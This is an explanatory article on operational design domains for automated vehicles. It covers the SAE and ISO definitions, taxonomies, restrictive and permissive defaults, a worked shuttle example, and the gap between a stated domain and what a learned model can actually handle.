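# Operational design domains: stating the conditions under which a learned system can be trusted

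## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where manufacturers use it to state on which roads, in what weather, at what hours and at what speeds a vehicle may drive itself. Engineers have since applied it to ships, trains and farm robots. The idea assumes that every such system has limits and that someone should write them down before the system reaches them. The same need arises with general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which people use for tasks that nobody specified in advance.

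A city might approve a driverless shuttle to run on dry roads in daylight. If heavy rain begins during an afternoon trip, the shuttle's hardware and software still work as before, but water hides the lane markings, raindrops scatter the laser pulses that the sensors rely on, and the tyres need a longer distance to stop. The evidence behind the city's approval came from dry roads, so it can't be used to predict how the shuttle will behave in the rain. Because the operational design domain (ODD) lists "dry" among its conditions, the shuttle, or whoever is supervising it, has a clear reason to stop. Without that list, people would not debate whether the shuttle should run in rain until something had gone wrong.

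### The SAE definition, piece by piece

Most of the field takes its definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. J3016 defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that have to be present or absent.

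Each feature of a vehicle has its own ODD, so a parking feature and a motorway feature in the same car have separate ones. A feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables define it, because the feature works as designed only when all of those variables are within their limits at once. The shuttle's ODD requires dry conditions, daylight, the approved route and a speed below the limit set for the shuttle, and the shuttle is outside its ODD if any one of these conditions fails.

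"Designed to function" refers to the manufacturer's intention. The manufacturer decides what the ODD is, and SAE adds in a footnote that the limits may reflect revenue or risk management as well as technology. A stated domain can therefore be narrower or wider than the conditions the system can handle. The 2022 draft of a later ISO standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, instead describes the ODD as the conditions within which the system is able to drive safely. The two descriptions give different domains whenever a manufacturer is mistaken about what its system can do.

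SAE's examples show how tight or loose the conditions can be. One vehicle drives only within a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. A truck carries parts by day along one prescribed route from a fenced-off sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. A motorway feature requires slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no construction work.

Conditions such as rain and worn lane lines can change within seconds, and SAE does not count each change as an exit from the ODD. The automated system determines when a change is serious enough to require a handover or a stop. In SAE's example, a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch without them and keeps driving by using a digital map and following the car ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, the feature asks the human to take over. This is sensible,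 since a car that stopped at every worn patch of paint would be a hazard. But it means that the limits applied in operation differ from the written ones by some margin, which J3016 does not quantify.

### Who is driving: Levels 3, 4 and 5

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to which parts of the *dynamic driving task* the human and the system each perform. This task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not include deciding where to go or when to leave. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the entire task on a sustained basis, and the term covers only Levels 3 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system does part of the task while a human drives and supervises.

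At Level 3 the system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a person has to be ready to take over. A typical feature drives through traffic jams on motorways. When the jam clears, the feature has reached the end of its domain and prompts the person to resume driving. SAE expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. At Level 4 the system must also be able to continue without a response. A passenger who is asleep when the motorway ends can stay asleep, because the vehicle will bring itself to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition.

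The levels also differ in whether a feature must check its own ODD. Level 1 and 2 features have an ODD, but their definitions don't require them to check it, because the human driver is supposed to notice when the car is outside it. SAE describes all Level 3 and 4 features as designed to monitor and enforce their own limits, and not to engage outside them. The instruction "for use on motorways only" in an owner's manual can therefore be advice to the driver in one car but enforced by the software in another.

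The level alone is a poor guide to how capable a system is. SAE treats the level and the ODD as independent and holds that an accurate description of a feature needs both. Airport people movers have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because they run on a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 feature on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' criticisms of J3016, including that people still read the levels as a ranking although SAE calls them nominal, and that the scheme offers little on the environments and infrastructure in which automation will operate.

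Level 5 is defined as the level without ODD restrictions, so a system with design limits on weather, place or hour belongs at Level 4 or below, however well it drives. SAE calls Level 5 driving "unconditional", but the system only has to manage the road conditions that a typically skilled human could reasonably manage, within its own region of the world. In a white-out, on a flooded road or on glare ice, it may pull over and wait, as a person would. The published version of the international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), more loosely describes the Level 5 domain as unlimited, with operation possible everywhere. Kim and colleagues point out that "unconditional" in J3016 does not mean anywhere on earth, and SAE's own notes support them. Level 5 therefore still has an implicit ODD, the range of conditions that an ordinary competent driver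 can handle.

### Four domains that are easy to confuse

People often use "operational domain" and "operational design domain" as if they were the same. Four terms keep the design apart from the world.

| Term | Meaning | The shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions the system is designed for | Dry roads, daylight, the approved route |
| Operational domain | The real-world conditions a system may meet | Rain, night, fog, roadworks and whatever else roads bring |
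| Target operational domain | The real-world conditions of the place of deployment | This city's streets and climate, wet afternoons included |
| Current operational domain | The conditions at this moment | Heavy rain, two in the afternoon, halfway along the route |

Let *D* be the set of all conditions that satisfy the ODD, *T* the set of conditions in the target operational domain, and *c(t)* the current conditions at time *t*. Before deployment, the operator wants to know whether *T* lies wholly inside *D*. A shuttle limited to dry roads nearly meets this requirement in Phoenix but clearly fails it in rainy Bergen. If part of *T* lies outside *D*, the shuttle will eventually encounter those conditions, and the operator needs a plan for them, even if the plan is only to keep the shuttle in the depot.

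The check during operation is whether *c(t)* belongs to *D*. Strictly defined, domain exit is the first moment when *c(t)* is outside *D*. SAE's tolerance for brief lapses amounts to a limit on how long *c(t)* may stay outside before the system has to react.

The two checks need different evidence. An analyst can compare *T* with *D* using maps and weather records. Comparing *c(t)* with *D* requires sensors that can distinguish a wet road from a dry one throughout the trip. A system can pass both checks and still drive badly, because neither tests how well it performs inside *D*.

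### Why learned systems need the statement

In a conventional program, an engineer can, at least in principle, find the assumptions by reading the code. A model trained on data gets its assumptions from the training examples, and they are not written in the code. Engineers call the mix of situations behind those examples the *training distribution*. Good results on test examples from that distribution are evidence about future inputs only if those inputs come from the same distribution. When they don't, engineers call the change *distribution shift*. The inputs may change, as when a model trained on pictures of dry asphalt is given pictures of wet asphalt. The right response to an input that looks the same may also change. For example, a gap to the car ahead that was safe on a dry road is too short on a wet one. Systems-safety engineers describe the same problem in terms of control. Any controller,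 human or machine, acts on a *process model*, which represents the state of the thing it controls and how that thing will respond to commands. The shuttle's controller may decide when to brake by assuming that a given brake pressure slows the vehicle at a given rate. In heavy rain that assumption is wrong, and the shuttle can hit something even though every component works to specification. The ODD states the conditions under which the process model should hold.

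Some recent systems make those assumptions even harder to find, because a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decision. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group on automated driving to consider whether these "end-to-end" systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, Japan was concerned that outsiders can see little of how the model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an accident. A written domain gives regulators something they can hold the system to without seeing how it decides. This is more useful when the model is opaque, though it solves none of the problems Japan raised.

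### How the standards developed

The first version of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, appeared in January 2014. It defined only the three highest levels in detail and described a system as driving during a given "driving mode or trip". SAE has since deprecated the term "driving mode".

In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation published its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which asked manufacturers to document an ODD for each system, covering at least road types, geographic area, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and darkness, and any other constraints. The policy used J3016's levels, and by 2018 the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking was calling J3016 the de facto global standard for that reason. On 30 September 2016, the same month as the policy, SAE International issued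 a revision of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016).

None of this told a manufacturer how to organise the list of conditions. J3016 deliberately gives less detail about the contents of an ODD than about the roles of human and machine, because the range of possible domains is so wide. Several later documents took up what it had left open:

- A 2018 report for the US Department of Transportation sorted ODD conditions under six headings: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones.
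- UL 4600 (2020), an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe within its ODD.
- PAS 1883 (2020), from the British Standards Institution, provides a taxonomy of the attributes that an ODD should cover.
- ISO 34503 (2023) specifies an international taxonomy together with a format for writing the ODD, and leaves out both the test procedures and the monitoring of the attributes.

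European Union law also defines the ODD in nearly the same words as J3016, in its 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems.

SAE International's J3016 may be about to change. In August 2026 the standards seller DIN Media still listed the April 2021 edition as current. A month earlier, the technically equivalent ISO standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was still on sale in its first edition. Work on a successor to the ISO standard began in August 2023, according to the project entry for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* at DIN, the German standards institute. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agenda for a UN meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 includes an item headed "SAE J3016-2026". This suggests that a new edition of J3016 is finished or nearly so, and anyone drafting an ODD now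 should check the 2021 definitions against it.

Regulators have moved faster on requiring manufacturers to prove safety than on standardising how they describe the ODD. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems received formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). The proposal for it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, to document a safety case, and to monitor vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* reports that the working group listed a common taxonomy for describing the ODD among the items the original rules had not addressed. For now, manufacturers have to use the schemes in the British and ISO documents or devise their own.

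## Writing the domain down

Whoever writes an ODD can start from road types or from a map. Starting from road types means admitting whole classes of road, such as "minor arterials". The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose members included Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, advises against this. AVSC (2020) objects that authorities apply such labels subjectively and inconsistently. Its best practice works upwards from particular mapped routes instead:

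1. The developer chooses the route or road network that the planned service needs.
2. The developer records what is there, including lanes, junctions, speed limits, school zones, places that flood and the usual weather.
3. Tests on those roads show which objects, places and conditions the vehicle will have to avoid.
4. The developer describes, for passengers and road authorities, what the vehicle can and cannot handle.

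If the route or the service changes, the developer repeats the steps. AVSC wrote this procedure for managed fleets of Level 4 vehicles, which already stay inside a mapped area. The maker of a private car with a motorway feature cannot survey every motorway, so it still has to describe types of road.

AVSC also holds that outsiders cannot work out a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, because the ODD's limits are not purely technical. A regulator who wants to know those limits therefore depends on what the manufacturer writes.

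### The checklist of conditions

A drafter needs a list of conditions to go through, and the standards supply one. BSI's *PAS 1883:2020 Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system* (2020) sets out a minimum hierarchy of attributes for companies running trials and makers of Level 3 and 4 systems. ISO 34503 has a similar hierarchy, which divides all conditions into three classes.

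| Class | Main attributes |
|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Zones; drivable area (type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface); junctions; basic, special and temporary structures |
| Environmental conditions | Weather (air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall); particulates; illumination; connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents, meaning anyone who uses the road; the automated vehicle itself |

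Some of the placements are surprising. Traffic lights and opening bridges belong to scenery because they stay in one place, even though their state changes. Mobile data connections are grouped with the weather. Zones include school zones, ports and "interference" zones, such as streets between tall buildings or roads under dense foliage.

A drafter may add new attributes and leave out those that do not matter to the system. ISO requires anyone who adds an attribute to justify it and put it in the right place in the hierarchy. Every attribute, old or new, needs an objective measurement.

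### Three kinds of statement

The drafter then turns attributes into statements. An inclusion allows a condition ("include local roads"), an exclusion rules one out ("exclude roundabouts"), and a conditional statement makes one limit depend on another.

Under ISO's rules, a drafter who includes an attribute also includes every sub-attribute beneath it, even those the text never mentions, so "include rainfall" covers even a cloudburst. In ISO's example, a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, and the drafter should state that limit at the next level down. ISO's 2022 draft used "shall" here, but the published edition uses "should", which in standards language turns a requirement into a recommendation. The change probably matters little, because the published edition still requires a more detailed description whenever a particular system needs one.

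Boundaries need numbers because people use the same words for different things. AVSC defines heavy rain as more than 7.6 mm/h. ASAM, a non-profit association that writes standards for automotive development tools, gives an example in which heavy rain means more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Rain falling at 6 mm/h in drops that large is moderate on AVSC's scale but heavy in ASAM's example, so a vehicle barred from heavy rain could keep driving under the first definition but would have to stop under the second.

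For conditional statements, ISO's example is a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 km/h when there is no rain and at up to 40 km/h when there is. If *v* is the speed in km/h and *r* the rainfall, the domain contains the situations in which

*v* ≤ 70 and *r* = 0, or *v* ≤ 40 and *r* > 0.

Separate ranges for speed and rain cannot express a speed limit that is lower in rain. They would either allow 70 km/h in the rain or forbid it in the dry. Under such a limit, a vehicle doing 60 km/h leaves the domain as soon as rain starts, even though its speed hasn't changed. In practice, either the vehicle has to slow down before the rain arrives, or the drafter has to allow it time to slow down afterwards.

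ISO lets drafters include time limits in a domain's boundary. For example, a domain might allow heavy rain for up to two minutes. Such a limit specifies how long a brief lapse may last, which J3016 does not. However, the current conditions *c(t)* alone then no longer determine whether the vehicle is inside the domain, because the answer also depends on the previous two minutes.

### What happens to conditions nobody mentioned

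AVSC illustrates its method with a robotaxi service in downtown Detroit. Its table has one column for conditions "explicitly within" the ODD, such as light rain and light snow, and another for conditions "explicitly outside" it, such as mist and the densest fog. The table does not list moderate rain in either column.

A default rule settles whether unlisted conditions fall within the ODD. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British transport innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, compares the two defaults. A *restrictive* ODD lists the conditions the vehicle may encounter and excludes all others, while a *permissive* ODD lists only the excluded conditions and allows the rest. Both rely on an *ontology*, the agreed vocabulary of conditions and the relations between them.

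| Condition | Restrictive ODD | Permissive ODD |
|---|---|---|
| On the drafter's list | Inside | Outside |
| In the ontology but not on the list | Outside | Inside |
| Not in the ontology | Outside | Undefined |

Connected Places Catapult points out that the restrictive default fits SAE's definition better, since a system can't have been "specifically designed" for a condition nobody foresaw. ASAM also recommends this default for an ODD as a whole, but allows exceptions of either kind within it ("rural roads except motorways").

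The restrictive default protects less in practice than in theory, because software can check only the features that the ontology has terms for. Let *F(c)* be the set of features present in a situation *c*, *A* the set of features that the drafter allows, and *O* the set of features that the ontology has terms for. The situation is inside the domain if *F(c)* ⊆ *A*, but the software can check only whether *F(c)* ∩ *O* ⊆ *A*. If a water main bursts and the ontology has no term for it, the features that the software does check may all be allowed, and the software will classify the vehicle as inside the domain. Connected Places Catapult suggests adding an "other" value at every level of the hierarchy, so that a drafter can exclude "any other kind of junction". This helps when the sensors can tell that a junction is unusual, but not when they don't register the unusual feature at all.

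The words "restrictive" and "permissive" are easy to confuse. AVSC calls a condition "permissive" when the vehicle can handle it, but a restrictive ODD is one that lists such conditions. Connected Places Catapult swaps the two terms in one passage of its document. Writing the rule out as a sentence, such as "any condition not included below is outside the domain", is safer.

Defaults also matter when the ontology changes. If a new version adds a type of junction, a permissive ODD automatically includes it, although nobody designed the vehicle for it. A restrictive ODD excludes it, so tests selected from the ODD will omit it, even if the vehicle may meet it on the road. Existing terms can also change meaning. The 2022 draft of ISO 34503 gave motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians and people with disabilities as examples of vulnerable road users, and the 2023 edition added horse riders. An ODD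 that already included "vulnerable road users" might therefore have come to cover horse riders without any change to its text. For this reason, Connected Places Catapult wants every ODD tied to a single version of its ontology.

### A shuttle in ten lines

The driverless shuttle from the previous section needs an ODD of its own. A first attempt, with invented figures, might read:

- **Default.** Any condition that no line includes is outside the domain.
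- **Line 1.** Include the approved route, a 4 km loop between the railway station and the hospital.
- **Line 2.** Exclude roadworks.
- **Line 3.** Include dry conditions.
- **Line 4.** Include visibility of 200 m or more.
- **Line 5.** Include air temperatures from 3 to 35 °C and wind gusts of up to 50 km/h.
- **Line 6.** Include daylight, meaning that the sun is above the horizon.
- **Line 7.** Include cars, buses, lorries, emergency vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
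- **Line 8.** Include shuttle speeds of up to 20 km/h, or up to 10 km/h where pedestrians share the roadway.
- **Line 9.** Include operation with a working data link to the control room.

This looks precise, but two of the lines are ambiguous.

"Dry" in line 3 could refer to the air or to the road. Ten minutes after a shower the air is dry, but the road is still wet. An operator who looked at the sky would send the shuttle out, and one who looked at the road would not. AVSC's Detroit table avoids the problem by treating precipitation and road surface separately, and the shuttle's ODD can do the same:

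- **Line 3a.** Include rainfall of less than 0.1 mm in the past ten minutes, measured at the gauge on the route.
- **Line 3b.** Include road surfaces with a water film no thicker than 0.1 mm, measured by the road-surface sensor.

AVSC adds that an ODD should use figures the developer can measure, with an allowance for error. If the surface sensor can be wrong by 0.05 mm, the shuttle should stop at a reading of 0.05 mm.

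Line 1 is harder to repair, because it conflicts with the default. Under ISO's rules, a drafter who names a zone admits everything inside it, apart from what the text explicitly excludes. Suppose a street market sets up along part of the loop. No line includes market stalls, so the default puts them outside the domain. But if the route counts as a zone, naming it has already let them in. Simply dropping the zone rule would not help, because the default would then exclude every slope, kerb and road sign on the loop, and the shuttle could never leave the depot. The repair separates the fixed scenery from everything else:

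- **Line 1.** Include the approved route, with the fixed scenery recorded in the survey of 1 March. Exclude anything else on the route that no other line includes.

Market stalls are now outside the domain, and the hill by the hospital is inside it. Line 2 is redundant, since no line includes roadworks. It is still worth keeping, because roadworks are common and a driver or inspector will look for a line about them.

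### OpenODD: a version for machines

The ten lines are open to interpretation, so software can't evaluate them as written. ASAM developed OpenODD to give ODDs a form that software can evaluate, and released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. According to ASAM (2025), the standard defines a data model for ODDs and for the target and current operational domains, with rules for including and excluding conditions. A drafter can, for example, store an ODD as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text data format, and convert between the two. In March 2026, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported on a talk by Andreas Richter of Volkswagen about how MOIA America, the group's autonomous-mobility affiliate, is implementing OpenODD.

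OpenODD separates the language from the ontology. The language provides the grammar for including, excluding and attaching conditions. The vocabulary comes from an outside source such as PAS 1883, and users can extend or replace it. In the concept document that preceded the standard, ASAM compares an ODD to a database query that returns every situation inside the domain and no others. Each situation must be either inside or outside the domain. One of the notations ASAM tried in that document would bar a vehicle from motorways in the rain with the line `SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`.

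Once both sides use the same vocabulary, software can compare a city's requirements with a vehicle's capabilities. In ASAM's example, a city requires vehicles to cope with dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, but bars lorries. The vehicle can handle at most medium traffic, no cyclists, and only sunny or rainy weather, so it may not drive itself in the city. The comparison still takes some judgement. A program that only compared numbers would also fail the vehicle on speed, because the city's traffic moves at up to 60 km/h and the vehicle's top speed is 50 km/h. ASAM does not count this as a failure, because a vehicle can cope with faster traffic without matching its speed.

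People can still write the wrong thing in a formal language. Another of ASAM's examples concerns a vehicle that may drive at up to 80 km/h but must stay at or below 40 km/h in heavy fog. In the keyword notation, the last line of the example makes low speeds suitable "except when" there is heavy fog, which, read literally, forbids the speeds it should permit. The line also uses a term that the example never defines. The notation was a draft, and software could have caught the undefined term, but the inverted condition is valid, so catching it would take a person or a test case.

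ASAM also discusses when an ODD is complete, and separates the completeness of the ontology from that of the description. An ontology can never be exhaustive, because nobody can specify every aspect of an open world in advance. ASAM notes that PAS 1883 also describes its own list as not exhaustive. A description can be complete relative to an ontology if it puts every attribute either inside or outside the ODD. Software can check this, which guards against overlooking a condition that is already in the ontology.

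The argument is sound, but completeness in this sense is easy to achieve. An ODD that contains only a default rule is already complete, because the restrictive default excludes everything and the permissive default admits everything in the ontology. Certifying an ODD as complete would therefore show that it permits or excludes every condition in the ontology, but not that its limits are sensible or that the ontology covers the right conditions.

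### Why a geofence is not enough

Written ODDs often cover too little. In everyday use, an ODD is frequently a *geofence*, a boundary drawn on a map, with a few words about the weather. Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik, engineers who had worked on a range of autonomous vehicle projects, argue in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) that this leaves out most of what matters. They note that US government guidance ended its short list of conditions with "other domain constraints". In their experience, the "other" category is long and hard to fill in without having built such vehicles.

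The blog version of their list, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), has a photograph of Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh, unofficially the steepest street in the world. The street is less than four miles from downtown, half of it is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. A domain defined as a circle around the city centre could easily include it.

Koopman and Fratrik list eight groups of factors that a drafter should cover:

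- terrain, including slope, camber, friction and roughness, which can change sharply over a short distance
- weather and anything else that disturbs sensors, such as glare, icing, vibration and electromagnetic interference
- infrastructure, including lane markings, traffic lights and lanes that change direction by time of day
- traffic law and local custom, including the way drivers signal their intentions by how they move
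- differences between regions, such as blue stop signs or traffic lights mounted sideways
- the speed and reliability of communication links, with people as well as machines
- the age of the map data, and temporary changes such as construction zones or hurricane evacuation rules
- how often each element occurs, and which rare ones, such as toll booths and police stops, still count as inside

The paper bases the list on first-hand experience, gives no figures for how often each factor has caused trouble, and calls the list almost certainly incomplete. This limits the list's use as a standard, but it still works well for finding gaps in a draft.

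It reveals several in the shuttle's ODD. Line 6 allows operation whenever the sun is up, including the minutes when it sits just above the horizon and shines straight into the cameras. By AVSC's figures, full daylight gives about 10,750 lux and a very dark day about 107, so line 6 also covers a hundredfold range of brightness. Koopman and Fratrik single out the minimum light that cameras need as a limit to watch. A police officer on foot counts as a pedestrian under line 7, but the ODD doesn't specify whether the shuttle can interpret hand signals. No line includes dogs, so under the default the shuttle is outside its domain whenever there is a dog on the pavement.

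Line 7 has to include dogs, and the developer has to make the shuttle cope with them, rather than leave them out and let the shuttle stop for each one. Connected Places Catapult says a "reasonable" ODD contains only conditions that one can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. Dogs can turn up anywhere on a public street, so an ODD that excludes them fails this test. A motorway ODD that excludes being overtaken also fails, because another driver may overtake at any moment. An ODD without cyclists may pass if the vehicle keeps to roads with restricted access. The dry-road limit in line 3 is a borderline case, because a forecast gives some warning of rain, but a shower can still start when the shuttle is halfway round the loop.

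Connected Places Catapult also objects to relying on geofences, although it accepts that early Level 4 vehicles need them. A geofence covers fixed roads but leaves out weather and traffic. It is also poorly suited to combinations of conditions. For example, a vehicle barred from rural roads at night would need separate maps for day and night. The roads inside a geofence can also change, which changes the domain even though nobody has edited it. Connected Places Catapult suggests stating which changes to the road network are acceptable and treating all others as exits from the domain. The survey date in line 1 of the shuttle's ODD is the strictest version of this rule. A single new road sign puts part of the route outside the domain, so the operator would soon want a list of harmless changes.

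### How much detail to write

A drafter could add another line to the shuttle's ODD for every gap, but has to stop at some point. Guidance from the University of York reproduces a detailed description of cloud conditions and warns drafters to consider carefully whether that much detail is appropriate.

Each new boundary costs money because someone has to measure the condition and test both sides of the limit. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of boundaries. Ten attributes with three possible values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and giving one attribute six values instead of three doubles that number. Nobody tests every combination, but Koopman and Fratrik warn against ignoring the untested ones. Factors that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and in a large fleet some vehicle will regularly meet the unlikely cases.

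Detail also makes an ODD harder to read. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of a vehicle that may not use roads with pedestrians or cyclists at night unless the speed limit is below 30 mph or the street has lighting. A safety driver would have to interpret that rule while the vehicle is moving. The document still recommends that the language allow such rules, because real systems may have limits this complex, and a simpler rule, though easier to follow, would misstate them.

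At the other extreme, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, reduce an entire ODD to six fields: country, road users, road types, environmental conditions, speed and additional requirements. They found ISO's scheme too detailed for comparing systems. If the shuttle ran in Germany, its code would be roughly `DE | ★ | U | LD | v2 | approved route`, which means Germany, mixed traffic, urban roads, daylight and dry conditions only, less than 25 km/h, and a fixed route as the additional requirement.

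A journalist or minister could compare twenty vehicles this way in a few minutes. But Betz and colleagues deliberately leave wind and temperature out of the code, so it can't record the shuttle's limits on either. The code also assumes that a vehicle able to use a type of road can handle all the markings, signs and surfaces usually found on it. That assumption would fail on Canton Avenue, which is an urban road.

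For weather, the drafter also has to choose what to measure. Connected Places Catapult compares describing rain by its physical properties, such as drop size and intensity, with describing it by its effects, such as visibility. Physical properties relate more directly to what happens to the vehicle and its sensors. But weather records and forecasts rarely include drop sizes, so an operator could not use a drop-size limit to plan the next day's service, and most people would not understand it. Visibility is easier to understand and look up, but the same shower can affect a camera and a laser scanner differently.

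AVSC accepts a looser connection between the terms in an ODD and what the vehicle measures. When a developer writes "moderate rain", the vehicle may not measure rainfall. The phrase stands for the amount of rain that would block the sensors too much, given the other conditions, and it gives people a rough expectation of when the service will run. That is enough for passengers, but it does not satisfy ISO, which requires drafters to define attributes so that the system can determine whether it is still inside the ODD. An ODD that has to limit the vehicle's behaviour needs quantities that the vehicle, or someone watching over it, can observe.

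Many developers will end up with a detailed version for engineers and a short one for everyone else, and the two can conflict. AVSC describes its Detroit service in a table and in a paragraph of prose. The table limits the vehicle's own speed to 35 mph, whereas the prose limits it to streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less. A vehicle doing 30 mph on a 45 mph street would therefore comply with the table but not the prose. The table also allows wind of up to 31 mph, while the prose allows gusts of up to 35 mph, which could be a deliberate distinction between steady wind and gusts or a mistake. A developer can avoid such conflicts by making the detailed version binding and deriving the short one from it, simplifying only in ways that make the limits stricter.

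## The stated domain and what the model actually learned

People write an ODD in terms of weather, roads and hours of the day because those are what they notice. The shuttle's object detector receives a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels as about 6.2 million numbers, and how well it works depends on patterns in those numbers. "Dry roads in daylight" covers an enormous range of images. The detector may fail on some of them, and it may still work when rain starts.

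The developer chooses the ODD and can change it by editing a document. The *validity envelope*, meaning the conditions under which the model actually meets its requirements, results from the training data and process. It can change every time the developer retrains the model, even if the ODD stays the same. Engineers can't look it up and have to estimate it from how the model behaves.

### Three sets of conditions

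Let *S* be the stated domain, *V* the validity envelope and *D* the conditions that the system meets in deployment. (The letter *D* stood for the stated domain earlier, but from here on that set is *S*.)

Whether a condition belongs to *V* depends on how much failure is acceptable. A condition *c*, such as "light rain, noon, city street", can produce countless different images. If γ is the highest acceptable failure rate, then

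*V* = { *c* : P(failure | *c*) ≤ γ }.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) defines the conditions suitable for a perception system in much the same way, with hazards in place of failures. Under this definition, *V* shrinks when the requirement gets stricter. It also averages over everything the vocabulary leaves out. A 1% failure rate in light rain might mean that the detector misses pedestrians more or less at random, or that it misses every pedestrian with an umbrella and one in a hundred carries one. An ODD without a term for umbrellas cannot distinguish the two cases.

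For conditions that occur in deployment, there are four possibilities:

| Condition in *D* | In *V* | Not in *V* |
|---|---|---|
| In *S* | The system works as intended | The system is inside its ODD and still fails |
| Not in *S* | The system stops although it could have continued | The system stops, and needed to |

The bottom row assumes that the domain monitor, the run-time check that compares current conditions with the ODD, notices the exit.

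The top right cell is the dangerous one. Its conditions satisfy the ODD, so even a perfect domain monitor would raise no alarm and trigger no fallback. Better rain gauges and light sensors would not help, because the conditions really are within the ODD. An out-of-distribution detector, which compares inputs with the training data instead of the ODD, might catch some of these failures.

In the bottom left cell, the operator loses money because the shuttle waits in the depot on days when it could have run. The operator therefore has a reason to ask for a wider *S*, but any widening beyond *V* creates new failures inside the ODD.

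Some conditions are in *S* but in neither *V* nor *D*. The ODD wrongly includes them, but nobody finds out until the system encounters them, for example when the operator opens a second route or the first winter arrives.

### A corner that the ODD lets in

Suppose the shuttle's developer extends the ODD to light rain. The ODD now covers rainfall *r* from 0 to 2.5 mm/h and sun elevation *h*, the angle of the sun above the horizon, from 0 to 60°. The two ranges form a rectangle when plotted against each other.

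In this invented example, the detector copes with rain at noon, when there is plenty of light, and with a low sun in dry weather. It can't cope with both together. Under rain clouds a low sun leaves little light, the camera lengthens its exposure, and drops on the lens blur an image that movement has already smeared. The detector misses too many pedestrians whenever

*h* < 6*r*.

This never happens at *r* = 0, but at *r* = 2.5 it happens whenever the sun is below 15°. The detector fails in a triangle in one corner of the rectangle, with an area of ½ × 2.5 × 15 = 18.75. The whole rectangle has an area of 2.5 × 60 = 150, so the detector fails in an eighth of its stated domain.

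A tester who varies one attribute at a time could miss the corner, because dry evenings and wet middays both pass. An overall average can hide it too. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 outside the corner and 1 in 10 inside it, and 2% of encounters happen in the corner. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.3%. A shuttle with a 0.5% limit would pass, although its miss rate in the corner is twenty times that.

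How much this matters depends on *D*. On the shortest day of the year, the noon sun in Bergen is about 6° above the horizon, so rain heavier than about 1 mm/h would put the shuttle in the corner at any time of day. In Phoenix, the noon sun never drops below about 33°, and the shuttle would reach the corner only near sunrise or sunset on a rainy day.

The developer could narrow *S*. Requiring a sun elevation of at least 15° removes the corner, but it also removes a quarter of the rectangle, and half of that quarter was usable. ISO's conditional statements remove less of the usable area. Excluding elevations below 15° when rainfall exceeds 1.25 mm/h, and below 7.5° in lighter rain, removes just under a fifth of the rectangle. The developer could also enlarge *V* by retraining the detector on data from wet evenings, or the operator could change *D* by not running the service at those times.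 But someone first has to discover the corner, and nothing in the ODD indicates that it exists.

### Ryan and McDermid's objection

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) criticize the growing consensus in standards that safety should be based on a rigorous ODD. They argue that relying too heavily on a domain written in human terms leads to false confidence.

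They argue that stating the operating conditions works for physical equipment because engineers can build a part for a temperature range and simple sensors can show when the part is outside it. It also works when a human operator understands the surroundings roughly as the designers did and can act when those surroundings change. Neither applies to a learned model in an autonomous system. In their example, the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ODD that covers weather, light and road layout would not exclude a scene with a mural in it.

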